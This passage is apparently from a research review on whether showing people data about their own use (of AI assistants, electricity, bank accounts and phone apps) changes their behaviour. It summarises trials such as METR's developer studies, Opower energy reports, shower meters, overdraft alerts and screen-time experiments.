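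Participants were good at predicting how long they would take on their own, but they underestimated how long they would take with AI, predicting 43.3 seconds when the actual time was 86.2. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, even though people copied 41% of their prompts from the instructions. On the easy tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

The average effects combine tasks with very different results. AI saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added about 35 seconds when the task was to name the colour that white and black make. Everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot, including people who would never choose it for such a question, so the study may understate how much time AI saves people who choose when to use it. But people in the first study, who did have that choice, did not save a significant amount of time either.

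The tasks did feel easier with AI. People rated their effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had predicted. Someone who asks a chatbot to add two numbers may be saving effort, even if she is wrong about how long it takes.

Practice with AI didn't correct the mistake. In the third study, 592 people began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone. The group that started alone used AI no less than the questionnaire group, so the difference came from the people who had started with AI. Those people were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. They may have just carried on with the method they had been using. The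 study took place in one session, so it can't show whether the effect builds up over weeks.

Experienced programmers made a similar but bigger mistake in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

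The measured times came from the developers' own reports for each task. They seem to have been able to say how long a task took, but not how much time AI saved or added. A person can do a task for the first time only once, so ordinary work never lets them compare that first attempt with and without AI.

A follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February no longer found a slowdown. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to give up AI for half their work, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies of usage records in which AI raised the number of code changes developers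 completed by between a few percent and more than 60%.

Developers who think AI speeds them up are therefore probably right by now, but they may still overestimate the gain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answer from 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

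METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's benefits than any other group in the survey. METR is inclined to think that they had learned from the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, although they may have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less. If METR is right, hearing about other people's mistakes can change people's beliefs about AI's benefits without any data on their own use.

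People are also poor judges of how well they understand AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own knowledge of AI and then took a test. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.055). All three studies came from one research programme, and the tests measured knowledge rather than whether people catch an AI's wrong answers. Still, the results give little reason to expect that people who feel competent with an assistant will know when to overrule it.

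### What a count of use would correct

These errors need different displays, and the simplest display addresses only the first of them.

| What people misjudge | Direction of the error | What a display would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| How much they use AI | Unclear for AI; both ways for phones and social media | Messages, sessions or minutes |
| What they use it for | They under-report requests for verdicts, and probably short prompts | Messages sorted by topic and kind of request |
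| How much time it saves | Too high in both direct tests | Times for similar tasks with and without AI |
| How well they understand it | Self-ratings barely track test scores | Results on questions with known answers |

Even a count that corrects people's beliefs about how much they use AI may not reduce their use. If people overestimate and underestimate their AI use about equally often, as they do with phones, some may use AI less and others more, as with Ana and Ben, and the changes could cancel out. A count sorted by kind of request is more likely to change behaviour in one direction, because the errors that Cheng and colleagues found were mostly in the same direction. It would also give the manager a better idea of her over-reliance than a total would.

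A count of messages can't correct a mistaken belief about benefits, and it could make the consequences worse. Suppose each of the manager's 400 messages dealt with one small task like those in the study by Yu and colleagues. If she shared their participants' expectations, she would conclude from the total that the assistant had saved her more than six hours that month. But Yu and colleagues measured a saving of 7.5 seconds a task, which would come to 50 minutes. An accurate count might therefore lead her to use the assistant more.

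## Field experiments with energy reports and bank accounts

Energy suppliers and banks have tested personalised feedback on hundreds of thousands of people, and researchers could use meters and account records to see what people did next instead of relying on their memory. Home energy reports sent by post cut electricity use by about 2%, and a live display in the shower cut the energy used per shower by 22%. An annual bank summary changed almost nothing, while text messages sent just before an overdraft charge cut those charges by more than a fifth. The effect seems to depend largely on when people see the information and whether they can act on it immediately. However, unlike a household that stays just as comfortable with less electricity, someone who uses AI less may not be better off.

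### Energy reports in the post

The largest trials tested home energy reports, which the company Opower produced for American electricity suppliers. Each report compares a household's recent use with that of 100 similar homes, shows how its own use has changed and suggests ways to save. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes programmes at twelve suppliers in its summary *Opower*. These programmes randomly assigned nearly 600,000 households either to get the reports or not. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, estimated that the average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would have.

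That 2% is an average over every household on the mailing list, including any that threw the reports away unread. Households didn't have to volunteer, and although they could opt out, only about 2% did in three of the longest-running programmes.

Earlier small trials, often with volunteers, found larger savings of 5 to 15%. A pooled analysis of 156 field trials of energy-saving programmes found an average saving of 9.57% in trials without adequate controls but only 1.99% in the better ones. In the best trials of home electricity displays, people saved 2.61%, compared with 8.21% in trials with small groups of volunteers and closely involved researchers. The study by Cheng and colleagues, in which people saw reports on their own AI use, had 52 participants. Any large change in behaviour found in a study of that size would probably be smaller in a bigger trial.

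Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. At one site, meters recorded electricity use every day, so the researchers could see how households reacted to each report. Soon after the first report, households cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1 to 1.3% of the average of about 30. (One kilowatt-hour runs a 60-watt bulb for about 17 hours.) Households that received quarterly reports then lost about half of this saving in the two months before the next report.

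Each of the first four quarterly reports immediately cut energy use by about 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day. If households had kept up all four cuts, they would have been saving 0.79 kilowatt-hours a day just before the fifth report, but they were saving only 0.35. At the rate the savings faded, the effect of a single early report would have disappeared in just over three months. Allcott had seen savings rise and fall in the same way among households with quarterly reports in an earlier trial in Minnesota.

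The pattern looks more like the effect of a reminder than of a corrected belief. People who learn that they use more electricity than their neighbours probably still know this two months later, but they may no longer think about it when they leave a room with the lights on. This is a reason to expect less from a usage display that people open only once, since their behaviour may change back even if they remember what they learned.

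Repeated reports made the savings last longer. After the first four reports, households' immediate response to each new one was less than a fifth as large as at first, but their accumulated savings faded less between reports. By the second year, households were saving about 3%. Opower then stopped sending reports to a random subset of them. Over the next two to three years, these households still used about 2% less electricity than households that had never received a report, and their savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. Households that kept receiving reports saved 50 to 60% more than those whose reports had stopped, so the later reports still had an effect.

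Allcott and Rogers investigated why the savings lasted. Some suppliers helped customers pay for insulation or efficient appliances, which keep saving electricity even if the customer forgets the report. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received reports took up such an offer, compared with 44 in every 1,000 households that received none. This difference explains only a small part of the saving. The rest probably came from habits and smaller purchases, such as efficient light bulbs. An AI user can form habits too, but her closest equivalent to installing insulation is changing a setting or cancelling a subscription.

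### Comparisons with the neighbours

An average saving can hide households that increased their use. The best-known evidence of this boomerang effect comes from *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007). The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and twice left a message on each door with the household's own use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving. They also drew a face on a random half of the messages, happy if the household used less than average and sad if it used more.

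| Household | Message | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use after the first message (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Numbers only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average | Numbers only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average | Numbers and a sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Numbers and a happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 (could be chance) |

Across all the homes that received only numbers, the rise and the fall almost cancelled out. The average cut was about 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day, which hides both changes, as the average did for Ana and Ben. In the homes that also received a face, the average cut was about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day.

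The evidence for the boomerang effect is weaker than its reputation. Every household received a message, so Schultz and colleagues could only compare each household's electricity use with its own earlier use. A household that happened to use very little during the two-week baseline would probably have used more afterwards even without a message, and one that used a great deal would probably have used less. This tendency, known as regression to the mean, produces the same pattern as a boomerang effect.

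Regression to the mean can't explain why low users with a happy face behaved differently from low users without one, because the faces were assigned at random. But the difference was small, with use rising by 0.65 kilowatt-hours more in the homes without a face. Going by the published figures, this gap is about 1.4 times its standard error (a measure of how far chance alone typically shifts such a result), so it could easily be due to chance. Over the three weeks after the second message, the gap was 0.88 kilowatt-hours, or about twice its standard error, which is on the borderline of what researchers usually accept. This later comparison also left out 41 households that had moved between the above-average and below-average groups.

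*Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Byrne, La Nauze and Martin, 2018) reports a field experiment that also took account of people's beliefs. Before receiving feedback, high users tended to underestimate how their electricity use compared with other people's, and low users tended to overestimate it. After receiving feedback and peer comparisons, households that had overestimated their relative use consumed more, as did low users. In a working-paper version, Byrne and colleagues described the increase among households that had overestimated as temporary.

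This is close to a real-world test of the model of Ana and Ben, and it supports the prediction about Ben, because people relaxed when they learned that they used less than they had thought. But the model predicts that equal errors in opposite directions will have equal and opposite effects, and Byrne and colleagues found asymmetric responses. They also warn that boomerang effects can occur even when a comparison includes a message about which behaviour is desirable, so adding a happy face may not reliably prevent them.

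To put a happy face on a display of AI use, an AI company would also have to decide whether high or low use deserves approval. Schultz and colleagues could draw one for households with low electricity use because few people object to saving electricity. If the project manager sends more messages than people in similar jobs, the company would have to choose whether to show the happy face to the project manager or to the others.

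It isn't clear that comparisons are what make energy reports work. Opower's reports combined them with tips and the household's own history. In *Is social norms marketing effective?*, Harries, Rettie and Studley gave some households near-live information about their own use and gave others the same information with a comparison to other households. The comparison made people more likely to engage with the information but didn't lead them to use less electricity. This fits the small extra effect of social comparison that Hoppen and colleagues found across many kinds of behaviour. A comparison on an AI dashboard might therefore get more people to look at the dashboard without changing how they use AI.

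### Feedback during the activity

A posted report arrives after the household has used the electricity. Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Salience Bias*, tested feedback that people saw while they could still act on it. They gave 697 Swiss households a small meter that fits below the shower head. For the first ten showers, it displayed only the water temperature. Then, for two of the three groups, it began to show how much water and energy the person had used so far in that shower, with an efficiency grade and a polar bear on a shrinking ice floe. The third group continued to see only the temperature. All three groups had a measuring device, so reactivity to being measured is unlikely to explain a difference between them on its own.

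The live figures cut the energy used per shower by 22% compared with the third group. The cut appeared at the first shower with the new display and had not faded by the end of the two-month trial. People mostly took shorter showers instead of turning down the flow. Their estimates of how much water they used also became more accurate, while the third group's did not.

Participants saved a little under 0.6 kilowatt-hours per shower on average, but the fifth who had used the most energy beforehand saved 1.47. Tiefenbeck and colleagues think the display removed "slack", meaning energy that people had used because they weren't paying attention, rather than because they particularly wanted a long shower.

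One of the two groups with live figures could also see how much water the previous shower had used. This made no further difference, even in two-person homes, where each person could check on the other. Across many trials, Harkin and colleagues found larger effects when someone else saw the results, so being seen by others may matter less when the feedback is well timed.

Live feedback saved much less energy when it covered the whole home than when it covered only the shower. All the participants had previously taken part in a trial of feedback on their total electricity use, in which households saved an average of 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 1.2 with the shower meter. Houde, Todd and colleagues' *Real-time Feedback and Electricity Consumption* reports that live feedback on the whole home cut electricity use by 5.7%, with significant declines for up to four weeks. A person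 looking at a whole-home display has to work out which appliance is responsible for the number, while a person in the shower has only one thing to turn off.

The 697 households had volunteered, and people who volunteer for an energy study may be unusually willing to save energy. Researchers later fitted the same meters in 265 rooms at six Swiss hotels, whose guests had not volunteered and paid nothing extra for hot water. Guests who saw the live figures used 11.4% less energy per shower than guests who saw only the temperature. This is about half the effect in the homes, but hotel showers used less energy even without the live figures. The researchers estimate that this lower starting point alone could explain almost all the difference between the effect in the hotels and the effect on people's first few showers at home.

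The hotel trial therefore suggests that live feedback can work on people who never asked for it. It can't show whether the effect lasts, because most guests stayed for a few nights at most. Some guests may also have taken the display as a sign that the hotel was monitoring them.

### A reason to look at the display

In *Knowledge is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2013) gave people both live information and a reason to use it. Their trial covered 437 households in Connecticut in the summer of 2011. On six days, the researchers raised the price of electricity steeply for two to four hours. Each household that faced the higher prices had an account with $100 in it, from which the researchers deducted the extra cost of any electricity it used during those hours. The household kept what was left.

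Some households faced only the price rises, while others also had a display of how much electricity they were using at that moment. Compared with a control group, households without a display cut their use by 0 to 7% during the expensive hours, and those with one cut theirs by 8 to 22%. Both groups received advance notice of the price rises, so the display mainly added information about how much electricity they were using. Someone could switch on the air conditioner, see the number jump and remember this the next time the price went up.

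Of the 100 households assigned a display, 28 did not complete the trial, mainly because installation was hard to arrange. Only 6 of the 130 households with price rises alone dropped out. Jessoe and Rapson therefore compared the groups as originally randomized, including the dropouts, and the display still made a clear difference. But no group had a display and ordinary prices, so the trial can't show what the display would have done by itself.

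Their results also suggest that neither early nor last-minute feedback is always best. Households responded more to a rise of 50 cents per kilowatt-hour with a day's notice than to a rise of $1.25 with half an hour's notice. A person can cut a shower short immediately but needs notice to rearrange an afternoon. Similarly, a prompt at 11 at night might persuade the manager to close her laptop, but it would come too late for her to arrange to talk to a friend about the job offer instead.

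Feedback on energy use works better when people can save money by cutting back, but it can work without that incentive. *Promoting Energy Conservation*, by Cherry, McEvoy and Mohr, found that messages comparing residents' electricity use with that of similar households were less effective when the rent included electricity. The hotel guests, however, cut their use even though they had nothing to gain financially. A person who pays a flat monthly fee for an AI assistant is in much the same position as those guests, since one more message costs her nothing. A display can show her how many messages she has sent, but it can't give her a financial reason to send fewer.

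### Annual summaries and overdraft alerts

In *Message received?*, Hunt, Kelly and Garavito (2015) compared a retrospective report with more timely feedback. They worked for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, and mainly used the monthly records of 500,000 customers of one large bank. British banks had agreed to send customers an annual summary of their current account, in the hope that people would avoid charges or move to a better account. The banks introduced the summaries gradually, so the researchers could compare customers who had received one with those who had not yet received one.

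The summaries had no detectable effect on overdraft charges at the main bank, on average balances or on whether people moved to another bank. The only notable change was a small increase in people switching to a different account at the same bank, and only after the first summary. At a second bank, overdraft charges appeared to rise by five pence a month, but Hunt and colleagues suspect flaws in the data were the cause.

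Customers thought better of the summaries than these results suggest. In a survey that Hunt and colleagues cite, 63% of people who had received one said it helped them at least somewhat to understand the costs and benefits of their account. The survey also showed how easily people overlook a report, since about 58% of account holders had received a summary but only 26% of respondents said they had. If people tell an AI company that their usage report was interesting, that is evidence that they read it, but weak evidence that they will act on it.

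Hunt and colleagues think the summaries failed because they came too rarely, came at the wrong time, and didn't make clear what to do. Text alerts and mobile banking apps did better on all three counts. Customers who signed up for text alerts paid 6% less in charges for unarranged overdrafts (those the bank hasn't agreed to). Those who signed up for the app paid 8% less, and those who used both paid 24% less. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because an alert warns people that their money is running out and the app lets them transfer some immediately.

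These figures are less certain because the customers had chosen to sign up. Charges tended to rise in the months before someone signed up for text alerts, and may well have fallen afterwards even without the alerts. Hunt and colleagues allowed for the four months before sign-up and the two months after it, but they could not rule out that some people had signed up as part of a wider effort to sort out their finances. At the second bank, they studied the many customers who installed the app as soon as it came out, probably because it was new rather than because they had resolved to manage their money better. Those customers' charges fell by 5%.

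The FCA's *Sending out an SMS* avoided the problem by examining what happened when banks enrolled customers in alerts automatically. According to Fincap, a British initiative on managing money, text messages sent just before a charge reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 21 to 25%, compared with 6% among customers who had chosen to receive text alerts. One likely reason is that the 6% figure covered every kind of alert, including routine balance messages, whereas the automatic alerts arrived when there was a particular charge to avoid.

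Automatic enrolment also matters because few people sign up for feedback. According to Fincap, only 3 to 8% of customers had registered for any kind of alert by 2015. If 5% of customers sign up and pay average charges, a 23% cut in their charges would lower total charges by only about 1%. Banks had little financial reason to enrol everyone else, since financial firms made £2.3 billion from overdrafts in 2016. In 2017 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, ordered banks to alert customers who could still avoid a charge.

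The alerts in the 2015 study also led customers who signed up for them to keep an average of £307 less in their current accounts, a fall of 24%. Hunt and colleagues consider this a benefit, because current accounts pay little or no interest and people no longer needed such a large cushion against charges. But it also means that people had begun to depend on the alerts to guard against charges, which they had previously done themselves. If an AI assistant warned the manager about some of its doubtful answers, she might likewise check the others less carefully. Whether the warnings helped her overall would depend on how many wrong answers they missed.

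### Why using less AI is not like using less electricity

Some AI use, such as the easy tasks that people gave a chatbot in the study by Yu and colleagues, resembles the water people waste in the shower. A live display might help people notice such requests and stop making them, with little or no loss.

Most of the manager's requests are not of this kind, though, and she can't tell from a count which ones are. Someone trying to save electricity can see that a light is on in an empty room, but someone trying to avoid wrong answers usually can't see which answers are wrong. Suppose again that she accepts every answer, that one in ten is wrong and that she cuts back evenly. If a display had the same effect on her as an energy report, she would send 8 fewer of her 400 monthly messages, avoiding about 1 wrong answer and losing about 7 right ones. If the effect were as large as the shower meter's,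 she would send 88 fewer, avoiding about 9 wrong answers and losing about 79 right ones.

An average reduction is also less useful for AI use than for electricity. A kilowatt-hour saved is worth about the same to a supplier whichever household saves it, so a supplier can be satisfied with an average cut of 2% even if some households use more. With AI, it matters who changes and how. If a worker who checks every answer stops using a helpful tool, that does not make up for a colleague who keeps accepting wrong answers.

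Overdraft alerts are a closer parallel to what an AI display would need to do. They warn customers about one event that almost nobody wants, while there is still time to prevent it. They don't aim to reduce spending in general, and a customer who avoids a charge may spend just as much as before. Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong answers, so the equivalent would be a warning just before someone accepts one. A bank can calculate when an account is about to run out of money, but an AI company often doesn't know which of its assistant's answers are wrong, and if it did, it would do better to correct them than to warn users.

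Requests for a verdict are easier to recognise because of their wording. When the manager types "Should I take the job?", a prompt could appear before the answer and offer to set out her options instead. Like the shower meter, it would address a single activity while she was doing it, and like an overdraft alert, it would give her something specific to do. The system would sometimes misclassify her messages, because deciding which ones ask for a verdict takes judgement.

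A user might also want to be told whether she uses AI too much. Hardly anyone is glad to pay an overdraft charge, and the households in the shower trial lost little by finishing sooner. People differ much more about AI. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, fewer than half of those who saw their own histories said they used it more than they would like. A prompt that steered all of them away from the same requests would help some to act on a decision they had already made and would hinder others.

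## Trials of screen-time tracking on phones

Screen-time tracking on phones is the closest precedent for showing people their AI use. People pick up their phones out of habit, many would like to use them less, and Apple and Google have offered built-in usage reports since 2018. Phone makers and app companies, like AI companies, can also gain from heavy use. Trials suggest that tracking makes people better informed about their phone use, but there is little evidence that it reduces that use. Time limits, payments and duller screens have reduced use more, although people shift some of the time they save on one app to another.

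### Tracking on its own

*Your Screen-Time App Is Keeping Track* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports a field study of 242 people, run soon after the built-in reports came out. Zimmermann's later essay, *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy*, describes how the participants, students at IE University in Spain, turned on tracking and sent in screenshots of their usage graphs. Nobody told them to set time limits or use any other control. They became better at estimating their screen time, and many enjoyed the tracking and said it gave them a sense of control. But the screenshots showed no fall in overall screen time, and 48% of the students said tracking had not changed their behaviour.

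The average could stay the same even if some students cut back and others used their phones more, as with Ana and Ben. The study could also have missed an immediate drop if the phones only began keeping records when students turned tracking on, because there would be no earlier week to compare with.

In a second online study, of 139 people, Zimmermann found that people preferred tracking to blocking apps or being nudged, even though they thought tracking would do less to reduce their screen time. Zimmermann suggests that checking a report can feel like progress and so replace doing something harder. In another survey, about 90% of IE students wanted to use their phones less and had already tried, so not wanting to change doesn't seem to explain the preference, at least among those students.

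Pop-up notices about phone use did no better than tracking alone in a two-month experiment by Loid, Täht and Rozgonjuk (2020), *Do pop-up notifications regarding smartphone use decrease screen time, phone checking behavior*. They randomly assigned 73 people to three groups. Two groups used a tracking app for three weeks. For the next month, one of these groups set the app to send pop-up notices based on their own patterns of use, while the other continued with tracking alone. The third group only answered questionnaires. The notices did not reduce screen time, how often people checked their phones or how problematic they felt their use was.

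The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 24 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is large by the usual convention. Harkin and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 when people kept their monitoring results to themselves.

Comparing tracking with no tracking is hard because researchers need a log to measure phone use, and a phone that keeps a log usually shows it to its owner. Loid and colleagues had no logs for the group that only answered questionnaires, so their screen-time result compares tracking plus notices with tracking alone. The best evidence on tracking itself comes from studies that controlled who saw the figures or collected them afterwards.

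### Showing people how wrong they were

In *Self-report vs. objective data. What impact of monitoring on smartphone use regulation?*, Josset, Mazengani and Ragot (2022) split 60 people into two groups, asked them to estimate their daily phone use over three weeks, and showed only one group the true figures. That group's estimates became more accurate. Its members also spent less time on some apps whose use they had underestimated and more on others whose use they had overestimated.

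Ana and Ben's model predicts this, and the group without figures makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation. But use changed for only some apps. People use many apps, so in a study of 60 people, use of a few apps could easily change in the predicted direction by chance.

A smaller study, *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2025), had 25 American college students use a tool named WellScreen for two weeks. Each morning they estimated how much they would use their phones that day, and each evening they revised the estimate. They then entered the figure their phone had recorded, saw the three numbers side by side and answered questions about the difference. They tended to underestimate their use of social media and productivity apps and to overestimate their use of entertainment apps. Because these errors partly cancel out, a single daily total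 would understate them.

The students' scores for positive mood rose by 10%, and in interviews they described using their phones more intentionally. All of them used the tool, though, so their mood might have improved without it. Smaller errors in estimating one's own use were associated with greater satisfaction and self-control, but also with more stress and more difficulty sticking to goals.

*Correcting Behavioural Biases in Screen Time Use* (Bhattacharyya, 2025) reports an experiment with 272 students at a Swedish university. Each student looked up their average screen time for the past week on their phone and guessed where they ranked among the participants. A random half then received an email with their true rank. For example, a student who had guessed the middle might learn that 75% of the others used their phones less. The rest received an email that only thanked them. About a week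 later, 199 students reported their screen time again.

Students who learned their rank used their phones for 15 minutes a day less than the others, or 5.7% of the starting average. The standard error was 8.8 minutes, so the result is compatible with anything from a cut of about 32 minutes to a rise of about 2. Both groups had looked up their own screen time, so the difference estimates the added effect of learning how they compared with other students. If the effect is real, it is larger than Hoppen and colleagues' results for unwanted behaviour would suggest, but the researchers measured it only once, within days of the email.

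Bhattacharyya also grouped the students by whether they had guessed their rank too low, correctly or too high. The email's effect seemed to be 22 minutes a day larger for those who had guessed too low, but the standard error was also 22 minutes. The other students showed no clear change, so the experiment did not find a boomerang effect but could not rule one out. On average, students believed that others spent 284 minutes a day on their phones, but the actual figure was 264, so many were unpleasantly surprised to learn how they compared. A comparison might lead more users of an AI assistant to cut back if they overestimate how much other people use it, and more to increase their use if they underestimate it.

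A much larger trial could settle whether opposite errors lead to opposite changes. Chen (2025), in *Managing Digital Addiction*, registered a four-week trial of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The plan was to recruit 1,800 people, of whom 1,500 would be students, and assign 600 to each of three groups:

| Group | During the four weeks | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Upload screenshots of all four weeks' use |
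| Prediction only | Predict next week's daily Douyin use, every week | The same |
| Prediction and feedback | Predict every week, then upload a screenshot of actual use and say whether the prediction was too high or too low | The same |

The final screenshots capture the control group's use from the phones' stored history, so those participants do not have to look at it during the trial. The prediction-only group shows whether thinking about one's use has an effect of its own. The trial also records total screen time, which can show whether people who give up Douyin merely move to another app.

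Most usefully, it analyses underestimators and overestimators separately, so opposite changes like Ana's and Ben's don't cancel out in an average. In an earlier study, about a third of participants overestimated their use, and the researchers planned the new trial to be large enough that each group would still have at least 150 overestimators after dropouts.

A weakness of the design is that participants may treat their prediction as a target. If someone predicts 40 minutes because she hopes to watch that little, feedback that she watched 70 would show her that she missed a goal, even if she already knew roughly how much she watched. The feedback group also has to find and upload a screenshot each week, which takes more effort than glancing at a dashboard.

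The trial was due to end in June 2025, but its registry entry lists no results or paper. Neither does the entry for an earlier trial by Chen, Xiao and Zhang (2021), *A study on the screen time usage*, which planned to include 1,300 students. That trial was designed to test whether people who learn that they underestimate their screen time become more willing to install an app that controls it. Trials can take years to publish for many reasons, so the missing results aren't evidence that feedback failed. For now, the main phone evidence on correcting false beliefs comes from two small studies, one by Josset and colleagues and one by Bhattacharyya.

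### Limits, payments and pauses

People may know how much they use their phones and still find it hard to stop. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), a 12-week experiment with about 2,000 American adults that focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Everyone installed an app that recorded their phone use and showed it to them by day and by week. Even the control group spent about a minute a day using the app.

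The researchers gave a random 60% of participants the option of setting a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people couldn't raise one on impulse. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people who wanted to continue had to wait before they could get more time. Of those given this option, 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. The whole group offered limits spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on the six targets than the control group. In the final week, the difference was still 19 minutes.

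The control group shows why a display may not be enough. The researchers told people their average use over the past three weeks, then offered a reward for accurately predicting their use over the next three. People guessed too low, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Their use stayed fairly steady even though they knew roughly how high it was, while similar people who were given a way to limit their use cut back by several times that 6-minute error. Not knowing how much they used their phones therefore can't have been the main obstacle to cutting back.

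The surveys also asked people how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set their limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect without this step.

They also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the six targets for 56 minutes a day less than those without the offer. After the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three after that. A period of lower use seems to weaken the habit, though the effect fades. A display could have the same lasting benefit, but only if it first got people to cut back.

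Making the phone less attractive also reduces screen time more than tracking does. *Digital Nudges for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2020) describes a three-week trial with 112 students in which one group turned their screens grey, another committed to time limits and a third only tracked their use. The published version, *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, reports that grey screens cut screen time immediately compared with tracking. Zimmermann puts this reduction at around 18%. The time limits had a smaller effect that built up gradually. Neither change had an immediate effect on well-being or academic performance.

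People cut their screen time more when they chose their own target, according to ScienceAlert's description of a 2026 trial by Sachdeva and colleagues. Of 149 volunteers, 55 chose a cut of 10, 20 or 30%, 62 were assigned a cut of 14%, and 32 had no target. Both groups with targets earned a small payment for each day they met them. Over 35 days, screen time fell by 49 minutes a day among people who chose their target and by 23 minutes among those assigned one, and it rose by 11 minutes among those without one.

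The researchers suggest that choosing a target may increase commitment. But people could also choose a target twice as demanding as the assigned one, so the difference may partly reflect tougher goals. The difference had mostly disappeared by a 28-day follow-up without payments, when the two groups were using their phones 16 and 11 minutes a day less than at the start.

Reminders worked in another small trial, unlike the pop-up notices that Loid and colleagues tested. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 iPhone users for three weeks. Half used Wellspent, an app that let them choose which apps they found problematic and how long to spend on them. When a session ran over, a full-screen reminder made them choose whether to quit or continue. It could also suggest something they had said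 they would rather do.

People who received the reminders spent about 29 minutes a day less on their most problematic app than the control group, with a plausible range of 16 to 43 minutes. The reminders may have worked because they concerned one app that the person had chosen and required a response, whereas a notice about overall phone use is easy to swipe away, but the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

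The main outcome Mertens and colleagues planned to test was a score for problematic social media use, based on questions such as whether it had harmed the person's work or studies. The score did not fall significantly, and people did not become more confident that they could control their use. The trial had aimed for 108 participants. One of its authors is affiliated with the app's maker, which gave participants a year's premium subscription.

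When someone tries to open an app such as Instagram, the app "one sec" first shows a short animation, usually for six seconds, and then the person's usage figures with a choice between continuing and turning back. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) analysed the histories of 1,039 existing users, who had used one sec for 13.4 weeks on average. They turned back on 33% of their attempts to open such apps. The number of attempts dropped steeply at first and levelled off after about three weeks.

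Over time, people also abandoned a smaller share of their attempts to open the apps. Haliburton and colleagues think this is because users had stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so the remaining attempts were more deliberate. Some users described this change, but another said the wait had become routine and stopped them less. Either way, people could still be opening the apps less often. For example, someone who goes from abandoning 8 of 20 daily attempts to abandoning 3 of 10 opens the app 7 times a day instead of 12.

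This study has no control group, no data from before people installed the tool and no record of how long they spent in the apps they opened. Its participants had looked for a tool and kept it long enough to contribute their data, so the study missed people who gave up sooner. About 27% took at least one break from the tool of two days or more, and their attempts to open apps were high when they came back, so the pause seems to work only while it is switched on.

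An earlier six-week study of "one sec", which Haliburton and colleagues summarise, tested the app's parts separately. The option to turn back reduced use more than the delay or the message did. If the same is true of AI, a prompt that offers to set out the project manager's options might work mainly because of the offer rather than any usage figure beside it. *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?* is a registered four-week trial designed to compare new users of "one sec" with a control group and to check whether the new users move to other apps.

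### What stronger tools add to tracking

In most of these trials, people in the comparison group also saw or looked up their own use, or at least knew that someone was recording it. The differences between groups therefore show roughly how much effect each tool has beyond that of seeing one's use or being monitored.

| Trial | What the comparison group had | What the other group also had | Difference in daily use |
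|---|---|---|---|
| Loid and colleagues | Tracking app | Pop-up notices | None found |
| Bhattacharyya | Own screen time, looked up for a survey | Rank among other students | 15 minutes less (could be chance) |
| Zimmermann and Sobolev | Tracking | Grey screen | About 18% less |
| Allcott and colleagues | Usage display | Optional time limits | 22 minutes less on six targets |
| Allcott and colleagues | Usage display | Payment to cut back | 56 minutes less on six targets |
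| Mertens and colleagues | Own screen time, looked up for weekly surveys | Chosen limits and full-screen reminders | 29 minutes less on one app |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Recorded screen time | Assigned target and payment | 34 minutes less |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Recorded screen time | Chosen target and payment | 60 minutes less |

The effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because some trials measured one app and others the whole phone, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Giving people more information had little detectable effect, while a limit, a payment or a duller screen measurably reduced use.

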